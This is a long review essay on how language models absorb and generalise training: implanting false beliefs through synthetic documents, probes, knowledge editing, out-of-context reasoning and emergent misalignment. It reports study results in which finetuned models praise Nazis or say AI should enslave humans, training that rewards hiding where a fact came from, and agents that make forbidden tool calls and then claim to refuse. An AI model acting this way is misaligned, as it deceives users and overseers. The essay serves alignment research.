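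The scoring has a similar limitation. Another language model, Claude 4 Sonnet, judged whether each answer fitted the false claim or the truth, and the researchers dropped ambiguous answers. For Fermi estimates, the judge's instructions required specific details of one version or the other, such as a baking temperature, so an answer whose numbers had shifted without any such detail would count as ambiguous. For causal questions, an answer that mentioned no false details usually counted as fitting the truth. The scores on these two tests are therefore not directly comparable, and both depend partly on which details the model mentioned.

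Document variety mattered most for indirect use. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 but varied the number of prompts used to generate them. At one extreme, all 40,000 were paraphrases of the background story. Models trained on these paraphrases answered direct questions about as well as the other models but did much worse on tests of wider integration.

Varied documents might work in two ways. They may lead the trained model to connect the claim with its other knowledge, as Slocum and colleagues believe. They may also state many of the consequences that the tests ask about, since a language model writing thousands of different texts about hot ovens will probably mention maintenance in some of them. The model that wrote the documents would then have done part of the reasoning, as with the inferences that Lampinen and colleagues added. Removing every document that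 mentions a particular consequence, then testing for that consequence, would help separate the two explanations.

### Challenge, debate and longer reasoning

A model can use a claim in many contexts and still abandon it when challenged. Slocum and colleagues tested this with a system prompt that warned the model it had just been finetuned on something false and told it to answer from common sense and first principles. The model finetuned on documents about Kansas still answered that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the model given the claim in a prompt correctly said that voters had rejected it.

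In another test, the researchers told each model that an answer containing the false claim came from a different model with false beliefs, and asked what was wrong with the answer. The prompted model identified the stated result of the Kansas vote as the error. The model trained on documents made a confused complaint about when the resulting abortion ban took effect, then repeated that the amendment had passed.

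They also had Claude argue against the claims over four turns. Models trained on documents usually stuck to their claims and often argued back with details from the background story, while prompted models often gave in. Such a debate measures resistance to persuasion as well as belief, and the quality of Claude's arguments varied. In the published Kansas debate, Claude mainly objected that such a narrow vote couldn't have had such large legal effects, which is a weak argument even against a false result.

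Slocum and colleagues found that the amount of reasoning had almost no effect on whether a model endorsed implanted claims. They implanted six false claims in Qwen3-32B, a model trained to reason in writing, and gave it up to about 1,200 tokens to examine what it knew and look for contradictions. It started on one side and ended on the other in at most 10% of cases. These changes were usually towards the truth for egregious claims and towards the falsehood for more plausible ones. The researchers suggest that current training may not teach models to question what they already take to be true, and that models with better training might do so.

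Evidence in the prompt was much more effective than argument. Models abandoned many of the implanted claims when a simulated web search returned a full account of the truth. But when the search returned the false account, the original model accepted it to a similar degree, even though it had learned the truth in pretraining. The test mainly shows how readily models accept a detailed source in the prompt.

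*How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief in your LLM?* argues that current measures can't distinguish a model that believes a claim from one that is playing the part of a believer. As a slight improvement, it suggests implanting beliefs that would be harmful to act on, because a model might refuse to play along with those. Slocum and colleagues ran a similar test. They instructed the original model to pretend that a claim was true, and it did so convincingly on ordinary questions. In scenarios where the false answer would cause real harm, it gave that answer much less often than the model trained on documents, at least for subtle claims and events before the cutoff. This is fairly good evidence that training on documents does something other than teach the model to pretend on request, but it can't rule out role-play that the model keeps up even when the answer does harm.

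### The inverse-cube law

The results for the inverse-cube law are harder to classify. Doubling the distance between two masses divides the gravitational force between them by four under Newton's inverse-square law, but by eight under the implanted law. After training on the documents, the model used the false formula to solve physics problems, but when the researchers asked it to criticise a text containing the formula, it correctly identified the formula as false.

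Assuming that the model believes the law is a good way to predict its answers to a problem set, but it would mislead someone who wants the model to check a textbook. An access table like Elga and Rayo's would need separate rows for requests to calculate and requests to criticise, just as theirs needed separate rows for Andy's walks and train journeys.

The criticism test may exaggerate the split. Its prompt states that the text contains a false belief, so a model with no settled view could pick the claim most at odds with the rest of its knowledge. A better test would include texts with the correct law and an unrelated mistake. If the model then labelled the inverse-square law false, its success at criticism would look more like a guess prompted by the warning. However, when the researchers presented true and false accounts side by side and asked which was more likely, models generally did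 not favour the false account for egregious claims, which is separate evidence that the model retained the correct law.

The training seems to have installed a formula that the model retrieves for calculations, without removing the knowledge it uses to judge whether the formula is true. The model doesn't believe the law in the full sense, since it doesn't rely on it consistently. But it doesn't simply disbelieve the law either, because it still gets the force wrong in physics problems that contain no instruction to pretend.

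The split probably arises because the false law contradicts far more of what the model already knows than a false vote result does. Under an inverse-cube force, a planet nudged from a circular orbit would either spiral into its star or drift away, so the background story has to explain how the Solar System survives. The more existing knowledge a model uses to examine the law, the more contradictions it can find, so well-integrated knowledge of the rest of physics makes the model less likely to accept the law.

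Across the 24 claims, prior plausibility predicted well how effective training on documents would be. Before training, the researchers gave the model two-option questions and measured the probability it gave to the false answers. This probability explained about 60% of the variation between claims on most measures. The model's own ratings of each claim's plausibility, from 1 to 10, were weaker predictors.

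Implausible claims also needed more text. Models typically began to accept a claim after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, but their answers on egregious claims kept shifting beyond that. One egregious claim was that programmers commonly write "ignore below" comments, which most code reviewers then obey. With the same amount of training, the model endorsed this claim 80% of the time when the documents were all different, and 50% of the time when it was trained repeatedly on the same 2,000 documents. The apparent credibility of the people and institutions in the documents made little difference. Whether the documents agreed with one another and stated the claim clearly mattered much more.

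### What truth probes can show

Two kinds of probe examine how the model represents the claims internally. One is a standard truth probe, which learns to separate true from false statements about ordinary subjects. Slocum and colleagues trained one on the hidden states of Llama 3.3 70B for 200 such statements, then applied it to the implanted claims. They counted the implanting method as successful when the probe classified the false claim as true and the real fact as false.

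Prompted models and models trained on documents both often passed this test, except on the most egregious claims. But the same prompted models gave up their claims when challenged, which limits what the probe can show about belief. The probe may detect what a model currently treats as true, which an instruction can change, as much as what the model would maintain under pressure.

The adversarial probes are a stricter test. The researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true claims in the smaller Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 claims that they hadn't implanted. They trained each probe on statements about 59 of these 60 subjects and tested it on the remaining one. A probe can use any single direction in the hidden states that separates false implanted claims from truths, but the direction has to work for the subject left out of training. The probes identified most of the false claims but missed all five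 about events after the cutoff and three of the five about events before it.

A probe might separate implanted claims from genuine knowledge by using differences in the hidden states other than truth, so its success doesn't show that the model represents the implanted claims as false. For example, a person may remember reading about a surprising discovery in a magazine and the boiling point of water in a school textbook. An observer who could see these sources in the person's memory could sort the two facts perfectly, even though the person believes both.

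Training on synthetic documents leaves such traces. The documents used words expressing surprise far more often than ordinary web text, and the probe relied partly on features that respond to whether something is normal or unexpected. Including true implanted claims made it harder for the probe to succeed merely by detecting synthetic text. When the researchers left those claims out, the probe detected more of the false events dated before the cutoff.

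Still, some of the separation may reflect disbelief. The probe also used features that respond to conspiracy theories, false statements about geography and history, and hypothetical scenarios. To find out which features matter, researchers would need to change them while the model is running and see whether it then defends or rejects the claim. Herrmann and Levinstein call for this kind of test in their requirement of use. A probe's failure to separate a claim is also limited evidence, because these probes detect only linear patterns and the model may distinguish the claim in some other way.

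### Teaching a model to accept facts in its prompt

When Slocum and colleagues put a claim in the prompt, their models used it widely but not robustly. Training on documents made this use more robust, but each claim needed a separate training run. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, tried to combine the advantages of both methods by training one model to treat any fact in a special part of its prompt as its own knowledge.

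The researchers generated about 10,000 false facts, each with 200 to 500 documents written as if it were true. During finetuning, they placed each document after its fact and computed the loss only on the document. This trained the model to write as if whatever appeared in that part of the prompt were true. They then gave the model facts it had never trained on and measured its belief rate, the share of answers in which it acted on the fact without mentioning the prompt as its source.

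On simple questions, the belief rate of Qwen3-8B rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 with 100 training facts and 0.86 with 10,000. As with the request forms of Jang and colleagues, the model seems to have learned a way of handling facts that applied to new ones. However, the test facts came from the same generator as the training facts, and belief rates were lower on two public datasets.

The original model's score of 0.09 understates how often it used the facts. It often used them but correctly attributed them to the prompt, which this measure counts as failure. That attribution wouldn't matter in a test of whether the model can apply a fact, but the researchers want the model to be unable to tell the fact from its ordinary knowledge.

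Except on events after the cutoff, the new method nearly matched separate training for each fact on causal questions and Fermi estimates. It did worse on practical tasks, where the model more often cited its prompt, and in conversations where the user cited contrary authorities. To discourage the model from citing its prompt, the researchers added reinforcement learning that rewarded it for acting on a fact without naming the source. This raised the belief rate, but it also trained the model directly on the main measure of belief. Because a model can earn the reward by concealing where it got the fact, the scores after this training are harder to trust.

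They therefore also examined the model's hidden states with a Jacobian lens, a tool that translates a state from the middle layers into the words it makes more likely. They counted how often words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared while the model was answering. When the prompt contained a false fact, these words appeared far more often in the original model than in the trained model, where the count was about the same as for a true fact. The original model had to process answers written by the trained model, because it wouldn't have written them itself. That could account for some of the difference, but the results were similar with the prompt alone.

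Models trained on documents about one false fact also became worse at answering whether something was real or fictional, and no longer clearly separated actual entities from Hogwarts or an invented mineral. The model trained with the new method, on thousands of facts, kept most of this ability.

### From a trial result to a treatment

MedKIT tests the practical consequences of true facts in medicine, where errors are serious. A typical update is that, after surgery for colon cancer, patients stay disease-free for less time on the drug combination FULV than on another, IFL. A model that has integrated this result should prefer IFL in an open-ended comparison and shouldn't recommend FULV over IFL when a doctor asks for a treatment plan.

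No method that Thede and colleagues tried produced a meaningful gain on either of those tasks. Finetuning's gains shrank more gradually from task to task than those of most editing methods. MEMOIR, the best editing method, gained 60 points on the trained comparison, 51 on paraphrases and 14 when the test swapped the treatments. It lost one point on open-ended comparisons and two on recommendations. GRACE and IKE, two methods that look up stored updates, gained 46 and 51 points on the trained comparison but close to zero on paraphrases.

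Methods that edit the weights directly lowered scores on open-ended comparisons by as much as 59 points. On the trained comparison, MEMIT gained 21 points and AlphaEdit lost nine. Thede and colleagues attribute the losses to interference that builds up over many successive edits. AlphaEdit's perfect score on aliases in the test of 100 edits is therefore weak evidence that it would work on a model that needs regular updates.

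The decline was much the same in all five models, including two that their developers had adapted to medicine. General medical training apparently didn't help them use a new trial result. Correct evidence in the prompt helped the models, but a standard keyword search had the right abstract among its first three results only about 40% of the time. Using this search raised scores on the trained comparison by 11 points and left scores on the other tasks almost unchanged. Letting the model plan its own searches did no better.

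These results look far worse than those for synthetic documents, but the tasks were very different. Slocum and colleagues' main model had 70 billion weights and learned one claim at a time, from 40,000 documents written around it. The MedKIT models had 4 or 8 billion weights and had to learn 283 trial results in weekly batches. These two studies don't show how much of the difference comes from the size of the model, the amount and variety of text, or the number of facts. At $80 per claim, documents for every trial result would cost about $23,000, which isn't prohibitive, though the computing needed for training would add to that.

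Forgetting might be a greater obstacle. Finetuned models lost 20 to 30 points on earlier trial results after learning later batches. SEEKR, which replays old examples, did best, and its score on the earlier results was still 30 points above its starting level. Replay has limited value for facts like these because they are largely independent, so practising one does little to preserve the others.

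## When training teaches more than any document says

The MedKIT models learned trial results that barely changed their treatment recommendations. This is what we would expect if training only linked the opening words of a text to its closing words. But models also learn things that none of their training texts state. A model can identify a city from thousands of distances to it, or start giving violent advice after training on faulty code. Isolated links can't explain these results, but the results don't prove that the models' knowledge is integrated.

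### Out-of-context reasoning

Evans (2026), in *Out-of-Context Reasoning in LLMs*, defines out-of-context reasoning as reaching a conclusion that requires non-trivial reasoning when that reasoning doesn't appear in the context window, the text the model is reading and writing. One example is answering a two-hop question without written steps. In inductive cases, the model trains on many separate facts and picks up a pattern behind them, which it can then describe or use. Evans thinks part of this reasoning may happen during training rather than when the model answers. He warns that testers often can't be sure a model reasoned at all, so they look for questions whose answers it is unlikely to have memorised.

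Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023), several of whom also described the reversal curse, ran an early test in *Taken out of context*. They finetuned GPT-3 and Llama models on descriptions of seven invented chatbots. In one description, the Pangolin chatbot answers in German. They then prompted the model with Pangolin's name and a question in English, and checked whether it answered in German. The training text had no examples of Pangolin's answers, so the model had to learn the behaviour from the description alone.

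With 300 identical copies of each description, the largest GPT-3 model performed the right task at most 6% of the time. It had scored 2% before finetuning, and the researchers attribute the difference to noise in their scoring. With 300 paraphrases instead, it scored 17%. Examples of other chatbots performing their tasks didn't help unless the training text also included paraphrases. Even the smallest models could recall the descriptions in response to new prompts, but larger models were better at acting on them.

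The tasks were harder when the prompt named only the company that made the chatbot, because the model had to combine two documents. The best model then averaged 9% across the seven tasks. GPT-3 models still had one clear success. With a certain prompt, they answered in German most of the time, although the prompt mentioned neither Pangolin nor German.

The models also learned to favor the more reliable of two sources. The researchers described 60 chatbots in reports from two fictional news outlets, TechNews and BusinessNews, which disagreed about each one. For 40 of the chatbots, the training text also included an unattributed description. In one version of the experiment, this description matched the TechNews report 75% of the time. When asked about the remaining 20 chatbots, the model repeated the TechNews description 92% of the time, although no document had said that TechNews was more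 reliable. The experiment tested whether the model recalled the description, not whether it acted on it.

### A city known only by its distances

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, tested whether a model could infer a fact spread over thousands of documents. They gave five large cities codenames, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and finetuned GPT-3.5 to predict distances and compass directions between each codename and known cities. One training example gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. That distance places the city on a circle around Sydney, and distances to three known cities are usually enough to fix its position.

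The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 km away, so that the model couldn't copy the location of a near neighbour. They also added noise to the distances, so that the model couldn't match them exactly to figures from pretraining. Ten models each trained once on 25,225 examples, 5,045 per hidden city. Their distance predictions for other faraway cities were off by 283 km on average.

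The models then answered questions that were not in the training text, such as which country City 50337 is in and what people commonly eat there. They consistently gave the right answer a higher probability than the baseline, which measured how often they gave the same answer for other codenames. A model that said "Paris" for every codename would not have beaten this baseline. The models did worse at predicting distances under 2,000 km, probably because they never had to output such short distances in training.

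In another task, models trained on inputs and outputs of a function identified only by a codename could write the function's definition and compute its inverse. If a model has learned that the codename stands for "add 14", it can compute the inverse using what it learned earlier about subtraction. It doesn't have to recall a stored pair backwards, so this result need not be an exception to the reversal curse.

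Training also worked better than prompting, which reverses the usual result for single facts. GPT-3.5 essentially failed on the hidden cities when it had up to 200 examples in its prompt and no written reasoning. However, Treutlein and colleagues had chosen tasks to demonstrate learning from training and did little to improve the prompts, and GPT-4 did better with examples in its prompt. The contrast with single facts still makes sense, because the prompt in a reversal test has the answer in one sentence, while the model has to combine many distances to identify a city. Training can do this gradually over thousands of updates.

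The ability was unreliable. GPT-3.5 failed to learn some of the functions and did worse than GPT-4 on every task where the researchers compared them.

### A direction instead of a deduction

A year later, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* that training can produce many of these results through a very simple change to the model. They finetuned Gemma 3 12B on hidden cities and functions, and on a task where it always had to choose the safe option or always the risky one. After training on the choices, the model could also describe its own attitude to risk.

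The researchers used LoRA, a finetuning method that leaves the original weights alone and trains a small add-on to them. They restricted the add-on to one layer and compared what it contributed to the model's calculation at 40 tokens, half from a training example and half from an unrelated passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. At nearly all of them, the contribution lay along the same direction. The add-on had learned to act roughly like a steering vector, a fixed list of numbers *v* that changes a hidden state *h* to *h* + *v* whatever the text is about.

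The researchers then trained steering vectors from scratch, which worked at least as well as the LoRA add-ons on the same tasks. For cities and functions, they added the vector only where the codename appeared. Training therefore amounted to a search for a vector that made the rest of the model treat "City 12345" as Tokyo when added to the codename's state. In the task with safe choices, the add-on's direction favoured words including "cautious", "lowering" and words for "reduce" in several languages.

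Wang and colleagues suggest that the model already has a representation of Tokyo, or of caution, which it uses for many purposes, and that training creates a way to activate it. Some of their results complicate this account. The learned vectors had little in common with the difference between the model's states for the real name and the codename, and repeated runs produced different vectors. An add-on trained on all layers also failed to transfer on the cities and functions. The experiments cover only one model, so other cases may work differently.

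If the account is right, thousands of updates adjust the vector until the predicted distances are accurate, and the model never deduces that the city must be Tokyo. Evans's definition still covers this case, because it includes reasoning that takes place during training. But saying that the model thought through the evidence is misleading.

The result is still evidence of integration, though mainly in what the model knew beforehand. Its knowledge of Tokyo's location, country and food must already be connected, or attaching a codename to Tokyo wouldn't make all of it available. The new association relies on these existing connections, which may also help explain why Balesni and colleagues' models could combine a new fact with an old one but not two invented facts. The models had no existing representation of an invented spouse from an invented city that training could use.

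### Learning a claim from documents that call it false

A claim can also spread widely when the training documents label it as false. In *Negation Neglect*, Mayne and colleagues (2026) finetuned models on documents that presented false claims along with warnings that the claims were false. Average belief in the claims rose from 2.5% to 88.6%, compared with 92.4% without the warnings, so the warnings reduced the increase by only about 4%.

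The models learned much better when the negation was inside the claim itself, and the training loss suggests why. If a document says, "The following statement is false. The antidote to karsil venom is dovamine", training still rewards the model for predicting *dovamine* after "The antidote to karsil venom is". The model could learn to give that answer only after a warning, but nothing in the document rewards it for answering differently without one. If the document instead says, "The antidote to karsil venom is not dovamine", the word after "is" becomes *not*, so the model has to learn the negation to predict the sentence.

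This also explains why the chatbot models could learn to prefer TechNews. Their training text included descriptions without a source, and these usually matched the TechNews version, so relying on TechNews helped the models predict other text. A warning that a claim is false has no such effect unless other documents show what the model should output instead.

The model endorses the claim in new contexts but doesn't integrate it with the warning in the same document. A person who remembered both would normally conclude that the claim is false. By Stich's criterion, the model's knowledge of the warning is badly isolated, because it doesn't combine with the claim to produce that conclusion. A high score on questions about an implanted claim therefore doesn't show that the model learned what its training documents meant.

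### One surprising word

Spread can be even less meaningful when a single word becomes more likely in contexts unrelated to the training text. The model that learned to associate joy with vermilion later wrote that polluted water is often a muddy brown "but it can also be vermilion". Sun and colleagues call this effect priming. To find out what causes it, they trained models separately on each of 1,320 texts, 110 for each of 12 keywords. The keywords were colours, places, jobs and foods, and the texts ranged from true statements to randomly ordered words.

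Of the eight features measured before training, the best predictor of priming was the probability the model assigned to the keyword in that text. Priming was substantial when this probability was below about one in a thousand, and there was very little when it was higher. The pattern held in PaLM 2, Gemma and Llama models. Since each keyword appeared in 110 different texts, the differences can't come only from some words being rarer than others.

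A plausible reason is that learning a surprising word requires a larger total change in the model. Raising a word's probability from 0.1 to 0.9 means raising its score by about 4.4 relative to the alternatives, while raising it from 0.0001 to 0.9 means an increase of about 11.4. Some of that larger change probably makes the word more likely in similar sentences too, as would happen in the table of venoms and antidotes if its rows shared weights.

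Priming was much weaker between themes. A text about vermilion mostly affected questions about colours and had little effect on questions about countries or jobs. The model therefore used its knowledge that vermilion is a colour, but not its knowledge of the colour of sand.

Two changes to training reduced priming by 50–95% while still letting the model learn the text. One rewrites the text to lead up to the keyword gradually, which makes the word less surprising. The other discards the largest updates to the weights. Since the model could memorise the text without those updates, learning it did not require the unwanted spread.

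### Old names for birds

The spread of "vermilion" involves one word, but narrow training can also change a model's whole manner of answering. In *Weird Generalization and Inductive Backdoors* (December 2025), Betley and colleagues finetuned GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with one of 208 names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838) that are no longer in use. The model then behaved in other contexts as if it were living in the 19th century. For example, it named the electrical telegraph as a major recent invention.

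The training text never mentioned telegraphs or gave a date, but the answers were all ones a 19th-century writer might have given. GPT-4.1 must have connected the bird names with other features of that period, which it could only have learned in pretraining. This is more than a loose association between words, because the telegraph and the bird names have only their era in common.

Betley and colleagues found the effect much weaker in open-weight models. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, finetuned two such models, with about 4 and 8 billion weights, on 600 examples that used only the archaic names. At most 10% of the models' answers to general questions seemed to come from the 19th century. In a larger experiment with 5,000 examples, the figure was at most 4.9%, whether all the names were archaic or all were still in use. So the archaic names alone taught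 these smaller models almost nothing about how to answer other questions.

### From insecure code to harmful advice

The best-known case of broad change after narrow training is emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one kind of bad behaviour starts behaving badly in many unrelated situations. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that had a security flaw and no comment or explanation. As expected, the finetuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new programming tasks.

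They then asked the finetuned model eight open-ended questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. A second model rated how harmful each answer was and filtered out incoherent ones. The finetuned model gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. These answers included praise for Nazi ideology, illegal advice and claims that AI systems should enslave humans. The rate was about 50% for GPT-4.1 and close to zero for weaker models.

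The researchers compared this model with several controls:

- **Secure code:** training on similar requests with safe answers did not produce similar misalignment, so training on code in itself was not the cause.
- **Requested flaws:** the training examples had the same insecure code, but the user asked for it, for instance to teach a class about security. This didn't produce similar misalignment either.
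- **Harmful requests:** training a model to comply with harmful requests made it do so more often, but did not cause the same broad change. The models trained on insecure code usually still refused such requests.

The control with requested flaws is the most informative because only the requests changed, while the answers stayed identical. Betley and colleagues conclude that the intention the answers seem to reveal may be what matters. Someone who secretly gives a customer faulty code is probably malicious, but providing the same code for a class is helpful. But the researchers chose the eight questions to reveal misalignment, so the 20% doesn't estimate how often the model would misbehave in ordinary use.

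In later experiments, a pretrained model with no conversational training also became misaligned, so safety training can't be the sole cause. Other researchers got similar results by training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and recommendations for extreme sports. Stopping training early is unlikely to help, because signs of misalignment appeared while the model was still improving at the coding task.

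Misalignment can even spread through training data that looks meaningless. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, a GPT-4.1 model already misaligned by training on insecure code generated sequences of numbers. The researchers removed sequences containing numbers with bad associations, such as 666, but training another model on the rest could still make it misaligned. Clarke and colleagues note that this transmission requires both models to start from the same weights. The numbers therefore seem to carry information about the first model's weights rather than a message any reader could find in them.

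### Why a general lesson can be easier to learn

A model could fit the training examples by learning only to write insecure code, and researchers have proposed several explanations for why its other behavior changes too. In OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's hidden states into separate features, to compare GPT-4o before and after training on incorrect answers. One feature became much more active after the training. In pretraining text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it a "misaligned persona".

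Adding this feature's direction to the original model made it give misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the finetuned models reduced their misalignment. The feature therefore helps cause the behaviour. Subtracting it almost eliminated misalignment in the model trained on insecure code, but not in one trained on bad legal advice.

This explains how the change spreads but not why training produces a general change rather than a narrow one. Soligo and colleagues (2026) argue in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that the general solution is more stable and efficient. As a simplified example of efficiency, suppose that a model's tendency to answer harmfully is 3*g* + *m* on medical questions and 3*g* on all others, where *g* measures a change in the model's general character and *m* measures a change that affects only medical questions. The factor of 3 reflects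 the assumption that pretraining has given general character more influence over what the model writes.

Training on bad medical advice requires 3*g* + *m* = 1. One solution is *g* = 0 and *m* = 1, which doesn't change answers on other subjects. But gradient descent from zero raises *g* three times as fast as *m*, because *g* has three times the effect on the loss, and it ends at *g* = 0.3 and *m* = 0.1. The total change, *g*² + *m*², is 0.1, compared with 1 for the narrow solution. The tendency to answer harmfully is then 0.9 on other subjects, compared with 1 on medical questions. If the training data also contained good answers to other questions, these would require 3*g* = 0, and only the narrow solution would remain.

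Soligo and colleagues found both kinds of solution in real models. When they trained a model to give bad medical advice and added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects, it learned the narrow solution and otherwise behaved normally. The general solution achieved a lower loss than the narrow one, was more robust when disturbed, and had more influence on the model's predictions for pretraining text. The last result fits the assumption behind the factor of 3.

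Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for narrower solutions by varying the learning schedule. They found no strong run that stayed better aligned on other questions while reaching a similar or lower training loss. This weakly supports the same explanation, because other changes to training might still produce a narrower solution.

### How broad the change really is

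The misalignment is uneven, so calling it "broad" can wrongly suggest that the whole model has changed character. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) could predict where it would appear. For each of 822 prompts from chatbot conversations, they measured how far the original model's hidden state was from its average state for the training prompts. After finetuning, the closer prompts drew more harmful answers. The correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and training data, but was close to zero before finetuning.

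The correlation overstates how well distance predicts a single answer. Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 similar-distance prompts, which removes much of the noise, and reported the correlation at the layer where it was strongest. Their automated judge's scores also correlated only moderately with human ratings (0.60). Even so, the pattern appeared in every combination and across many layers.

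The format of the training text also mattered. When Li and colleagues rewrote examples from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing their content, the misalignment rate fell by 52.5% on average. Betley and colleagues had found that asking their models to answer in the form of Python code raised the rate of misaligned answers, including in models that had seemed unaffected. In both cases, format influenced a supposedly general change of character, much as a colon could stop Jang and colleagues' model from naming a capital.

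Li and colleagues think these results count against the persona explanation. When they instructed models to play an evil character, harmfulness was unrelated to distance. They also question whether different training sets lead to the same direction inside the model. In one model, the directions for bad medical and financial advice were very similar (cosine similarity 0.77), but those for medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice made it more misaligned.

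These findings rule out a single switch that every bad training set turns on. They don't refute OpenAI's experiments, in which changing one feature changed GPT-4o's behaviour. A model may have several general tendencies that lead to harmful answers, each with more influence in some contexts than in others. Training would then strengthen whichever tendencies best fit the examples, and behaviour would change most on prompts similar to those examples.

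It is also uncertain how durable the change is. OpenAI reduced the misalignment of its insecure-code model to 0% by training it on only 120 examples of secure code, which might mean that the general tendency is as easy to remove as to create. But *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a similarly rapid recovery in its own experiments was largely due to differences in answer length. When the researchers made the lengths comparable, the models again went through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. The models may partly have been learning to associate short or long answers with a way of behaving.

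### What decides whether training spreads

These experiments suggest that a model applies what it learns beyond the training examples when three conditions hold. The model must already have a concept that fits the examples, such as a particular city, the 19th century or malicious advice. Using that concept must reduce the loss more easily than learning the examples separately. The rest of the training text must not penalise using the concept in other contexts.

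A fact about an invented antidote fails the first two conditions for spreading to the reverse question, although nothing in the training text penalises the reverse link. Pretraining has given the model no concept that links dovamine with karsil venom. Learning the forward link brings the loss close to zero, and learning the reverse link would not lower it further. Training on a sentence about an antidote and training on a set of insecure programs can therefore have opposite effects in the same model under the same training procedure. Mehri and Schütze's emblem results fit this pattern, since their models applied new labels to unseen places most successfully when the labels followed a grouping that the model already represented clearly.

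The last condition is the easiest for developers to control, but adding ordinary examples doesn't always have the expected effect. Betley and colleagues cite work in which models became misaligned only if at least 75% of the training examples contained insecure code. Clarke and colleagues found that harmless examples can also strengthen what a model learns from harmful ones, if the model can detect a difference between the two. Testing a set of training texts on its own can therefore mislead developers about its effect as part of a larger set.

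These conditions are not yet enough to predict new cases reliably. Old bird names fit the concept of the 19th century, but they also fit that of a birdwatcher with an old field guide, and it is easier to pick the right one after seeing the result. A model that had learned the second concept would have used archaic names but kept its knowledge of aeroplanes. Distance from the training text helps predict which prompts a change will affect, but researchers would also need to measure beforehand which of several possible concepts training will strengthen.

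## Why uneven transfer is taken as a warning sign for alignment

Predicting which concept training will strengthen matters most when developers are teaching conduct rather than facts. Alignment means making AI systems behave as the people responsible for them intend. Developers do much of this through training, for instance by rewarding a model for refusing harmful requests, and they judge the result by testing the model before release. If lessons about conduct transfer as unevenly as lessons about facts, a model could pass those tests and still behave badly in situations the tests didn't cover.

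### The argument in steps

1. Developers teach a model how to behave with the same kind of training that teaches it facts.
2. Such training can tie what the model learns to incidental features of the examples, such as their wording, format or setting.
3. Safety tests cover only a few forms of request and situation, and many of these resemble the training examples.
4. People then use the model in forms and situations that neither the training nor the tests covered.
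5. So a model that behaves well in tests may not behave well in use.

Premise 1 is a reconstruction. Without it, the experiments on facts would not bear on the conclusion. The other premises have defenders in the literature.

Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Chunky Post-Training*, argue for premise 2. Post-training turns a pretrained model into an assistant, using data that developers assemble from many separate sets, each meant to teach one behaviour. If the requests in a coding set happen to use formal language, the model may learn to answer formal language with code. When asked "Is 5+8=13?", Claude Haiku 4.5 replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. The model could evidently do the sum, but something in the form of the question triggered a tendency to contradict the user.

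The researchers found misplaced habits in all seven models they searched. Rewording the failing prompts reduced the failures only slightly. They could often trace Tülu 3's failures to patterns in its training data, which its developers had published. Their search was designed to find failures, so its hit rates don't show how often ordinary users would encounter them. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared three training methods and found that accidental patterns in the data often, but not always, made models worse.

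In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) cite a survey of 210 safety benchmarks, most of which assess only what a model writes. *Broadening the training set for alignment* compares the problem to teaching a network to recognise forks. It says most tests are like showing the network a new fork of a familiar design from a familiar angle, while real use might be like showing it a wooden fork with two tines from below. Murray and colleagues add that developers typically learn the full range of a model's failures only after release, from their users.

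The general idea goes back to at least 2023, when Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt used the term "mismatched generalisation" for cases where a model's abilities extend to some kinds of input but its safety training doesn't.

### Whether conduct is like a fact

Finetuning on example conversations uses the same loss as training on facts. Reinforcement learning scores outputs that the model writes itself. In its simplest form, the loss for an output *y* to a prompt *x* is

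L = −R(*y*) log P(*y* | *x*),

where R(*y*) is the reward. Like the loss on a sentence about dovamine, this one has no term for any other prompt, so the model's conduct elsewhere depends on how its weights happen to be shared.

Finetuning can produce both narrow and broad transfer. In the reversal curse, models fail to generalize a fact to its reverse, while in emergent misalignment, training on a narrow task changes behavior broadly. Refusal could well spread from chat to other settings, because pretraining covers both harmful words and harmful actions, so models already have a concept that fits both. But refusing harm in general may not be the easiest behavior to learn from the training examples. If every harmful request in training comes from a user in an ordinary chat, the model can also fit the examples by learning to write an apology after a certain kind of message. Training on tool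 use may also make general refusal harder to learn, because it mostly rewards the model for doing what users ask.

We can learn little about a model's conduct from the reversal curse, because a refusal contains nothing that could be reversed. A closer parallel is that a model's answers can depend on the form of the request. Jang and colleagues' model could name a capital after "is" but not after a colon, and a safety-trained model might similarly refuse a harmful request in a chat but not when it has tools. This parallel is a reason to test for such a gap, but it doesn't show that one exists.

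### Refusals in chat and actions with tools

Developers increasingly deploy models as agents, which carry out tasks over many steps. Agents act through tool calls, structured requests that other software executes, for example to open a patient's record. Cartagena and Teixeira gave six frontier models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, improper requests in fields such as finance and medicine. All six sometimes made a forbidden tool call and then refused the request in their final message. This still happened 219 times in roughly 4,500 runs with a system prompt telling the models to check whether each action was authorised.

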